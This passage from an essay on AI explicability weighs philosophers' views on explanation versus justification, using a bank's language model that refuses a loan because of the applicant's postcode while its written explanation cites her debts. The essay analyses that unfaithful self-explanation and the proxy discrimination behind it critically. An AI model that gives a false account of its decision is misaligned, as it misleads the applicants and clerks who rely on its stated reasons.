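Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that the right that matters to people, including in loan decisions, is a right to a justification rather than an explanation. They use a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he may have caught a disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. His motive explains the donation but does not justify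 it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk.

Babic and colleagues argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP are meant to provide motivating reasons but cannot. They prefer to ask whether good normative reasons support the decision. Similarly, an American appeal judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion without asking whether the trial judge, as a former prosecutor, secretly favours the police. By this standard, the paragraph about debt might be all the explanation the bank owes the woman.

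However, Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, no matter how well the trial judge had argued. The postcode seems closer to the bribe than to a private leaning, especially if it stands in for race. Their imagined system for allocating donor organs also counts against them. It is simple and open and uses sensible medical factors, but it also lowers the chances of patients who drive red sports cars. They use it to show that understanding a system can reduce trust in it. But the patients would be right to lose trust, and an explanation that gave only sound medical reasons would not have revealed the problem.

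Babic and colleagues would look for unfairness in the results. They describe a queue of 100 kidney patients in which 50 older white patients in poor health are ahead of 50 younger Black patients in good health. It would be hard to justify this order to Tom, a Black patient in 57th place. A bank could compare approval rates between neighbourhoods in the same way. As with an outside audit, though, the woman would still not know whether her postcode had decided her case.

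They also think that people, not machines, should write justifications, because writing them requires moral judgement. On their account, then, the model's paragraph would count as a justification only after someone at the bank had examined it and adopted it as the bank's reason. That person ought to check whether the bank applies the same rule to other applicants.

### Robbins's catch-22

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, also separates explanation from justification, but wants an explanation to give the considerations that actually contributed to a decision, so that a person can judge them. A chess player who moves a piece because the board will look more balanced may happen to find the best move, but nobody should take that player's advice next time. Similarly, the bank may have been right to refuse the woman, but a model that refused her because of her postcode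 should not decide the next application.

Robbins then argues that requiring AI to be explicable defeats its own purpose. Suppose the explanation for refusing a loan is that the applicant is short and lives in a mostly dark-skinned neighbourhood. A person can reject that explanation only if they know which considerations are acceptable, such as savings, debts and rent. But someone who knows this could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need an opaque model.

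Robbins would therefore tie the requirement to the decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Refusing a loan requires an explanation, so an opaque model should not do it. Robbins sees no such need for software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software was 93% accurate, against 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. If it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it, unless operators come to rely on it and stop listening for the signs themselves.

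Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to consider only college grades and an entrance test, and use machine learning to find the best way to combine them. It is also easier to recognise a bad reason than to list all the good ones. A bank can rule out postcodes without listing everything a covering letter might reveal about an applicant.

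These replies show that explicable machine learning can be useful, but Robbins's advice still seems right for ordinary loans. The bank could use a language model to extract the woman's income, debts and employment from her file, and a scorecard to make the decision. The bank would then know the cause of every refusal, if someone checked the extracted facts.

*When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025), a later paper, extends the argument to all post-hoc explanations. Robbins thinks that an explanation adds nothing of ethical value when the output can be verified. For example, if software classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can take a biopsy. The choice of the best candidate for a job cannot be verified in this way, and neither can generated text as a whole, although a reader can check the facts in it. Robbins also treats loan refusals as non-verifiable, and the bank indeed never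 finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid.

For decisions about people, someone needs to judge the considerations themselves. But Robbins thinks methods such as SHAP only put one opaque process on top of another. It is like asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members. Such explanations may give researchers ideas to test, for example about an unknown sign of skin cancer, but in Robbins's view they have no ethical value for either kind of output.

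Caruana et al. (2015) discuss a model that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in its data because hospitals had treated those patients especially aggressively, so checking the predictions against the records would have confirmed them. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma, and the way to foresee this was to find out what the model had learned.

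The bank's 100 reruns are also a post-hoc method for unverifiable outputs, and they reveal that the postcode mattered. They need no second opaque model, so the comparison with the outside committee does not apply. Robbins's argument is stronger for factors that nobody thinks to test. A model may in effect infer an applicant's race from a combination of details that each look harmless. A bank should still look for bad reasons, even if it cannot find them all.

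### What the bank owes its clerk and its applicant

Ursin and co-authors question whether explicability is a separate principle. One answer from medical ethics is that a principle can be justified by connecting general moral demands with practical decisions. Explicability does this by turning demands such as justice and avoiding harm into technical requirements for the people who build and use a tool.

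On this view, an explanation must give the real reason for a decision, even if another reason would also justify it. The bank may have a strict policy against discrimination, but its staff cannot apply it to the woman's case if the only explanation they see is about debt.

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, treats explicability as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless another consideration outweighs it. Accuracy might outweigh it in medical diagnosis, and speed in an emergency. Neither reason seems strong for an €8,000 loan, because the bank can take another day and has readable models to choose from.

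Cheon also disagrees with Robbins about who should receive the explanation. Robbins would give it mainly to the person using the system, such as a clerk, because an applicant can't tell whether her ratio of debt to income is bad enough to justify a refusal. Cheon replies that the applicant may need other information too, but she still needs the explanation. The clerk needs it to be able to accept or overrule the model's recommendation, while the applicant needs it as grounds for trusting that recommendation.

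Cheon distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. A company may profit from making customers trust its software but has no moral duty to do so. Its duty is to make software that deserves their trust, which requires competence and attention to their interests. The paragraph about debt fails both the clerk and the woman, because a clerk who would have overruled a refusal based on postcode will let this one stand, and the woman may trust a system that has treated her unfairly.

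### Do people know their own reasons?

Human loan officers may not know their real reasons either. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

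Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people can meet. They quote a researcher's remark that a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than "an unshaven, dishevelled bloke". The checker would probably cite a more respectable reason than appearance. Young (2022) describes research by Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about opaque algorithms than about human decision-makers partly because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

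Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but do not think it should require an account of a system's inner workings. When people explain even an important decision, they usually give a few sentences about the factor that seemed decisive, and the listener rarely needs more. Zerilli and colleagues would like machines to explain their decisions in a similar way, in terms of something like beliefs and aims.

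They are right that the woman would gain little from a list of the model's internal calculations. But the paragraph about debt names the wrong factor, and adding technical detail would not correct that. "Your postcode decided it" names the right one and is as short and simple as "your debts decided it".

Courts also look beyond people's stated reasons when they suspect discrimination. If an American employer says it dismissed a worker for being late, which would be a legitimate reason, the worker can still win by showing that lateness was a pretext and race was the real reason. Requiring the real cause of a decision by the bank's model would not be a new standard in such cases.

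The differences between people and models also affect what is reasonable to ask of each. A lawyer can question a loan officer under oath, compare the answers with old emails, and ask why another applicant with the same debts got a loan. The risk of losing a job or being prosecuted discourages the officer from lying, but it would not have made the shoppers' explanations more accurate, because they sincerely believed them. A language model cannot be fired or prosecuted, so any penalty must fall on the bank or its supplier, whose staff can testify about how they tested the model.

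The bank can rerun the model on a changed file in a new conversation, with no memory of the first decision, but nobody can make a loan officer forget the woman and assess her again with a different address. Researchers can send matched applications to many lenders, but this shows a general pattern, not the cause of one refusal. It is therefore reasonable to hold machines to a higher standard where the test takes little effort. Testing a model is also less intrusive, since people have a claim to privacy over their thoughts that software lacks.

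Reruns do not give certainty, because the model's answers vary and the bank can test only the factors it thinks of. Peters (2024) points out in *Living with Uncertainty* that even science done entirely by people leaves some uncertainty about its conclusions, and argues that explainable AI can still provide reasons that justify an opaque system's outputs. It is acceptable for the bank to be unsure exactly how much the postcode influenced the loan refusal, but not to cite the applicant's debts after finding in its own tests that they hardly mattered.

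### Judging the paragraph as an argument

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating self-explanations as arguments to evaluate rather than as accounts of how a model reached its answer. In their medical example, a model presents the evidence for and against several diagnoses, and the doctor decides. They also suggest using different models to argue for different views, so that people consider more possibilities before deciding.

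This could work well if the bank's clerk makes the decision. The clerk can check the woman's debts in her file, compare them with the lending rules and decide whether they justify a refusal. If they do, her debts become the real reason, and it no longer matters much why the model mentioned them. The proposal therefore changes who decides as well as how people read the text. If the model has already refused the loan and the clerk only signs the letter, the paragraph is still a false account of the decision.

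True arguments can still mislead a clerk who decides independently if the woman's postcode leads the model to list everything against her and leave out her eight years of paying rent on time. The bank could reduce this risk by removing the postcode from the file and asking the model for the best case on each side instead of a verdict. It could also run the file with different postcodes to see whether the arguments change.

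Where software does make the decision, Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that a language model could put the results of more faithful methods into ordinary words. The bank could give the model the results of the reruns and have it write the letter. Because the model might add or omit a cause, they recommend restricting its instructions, fixing the format of its output and checking the text afterwards.

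Their own condition, that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", rules out the letter about debt. If the woman acted on it by paying off €4,500 and applying again, the model would still refuse her because of where she lives.
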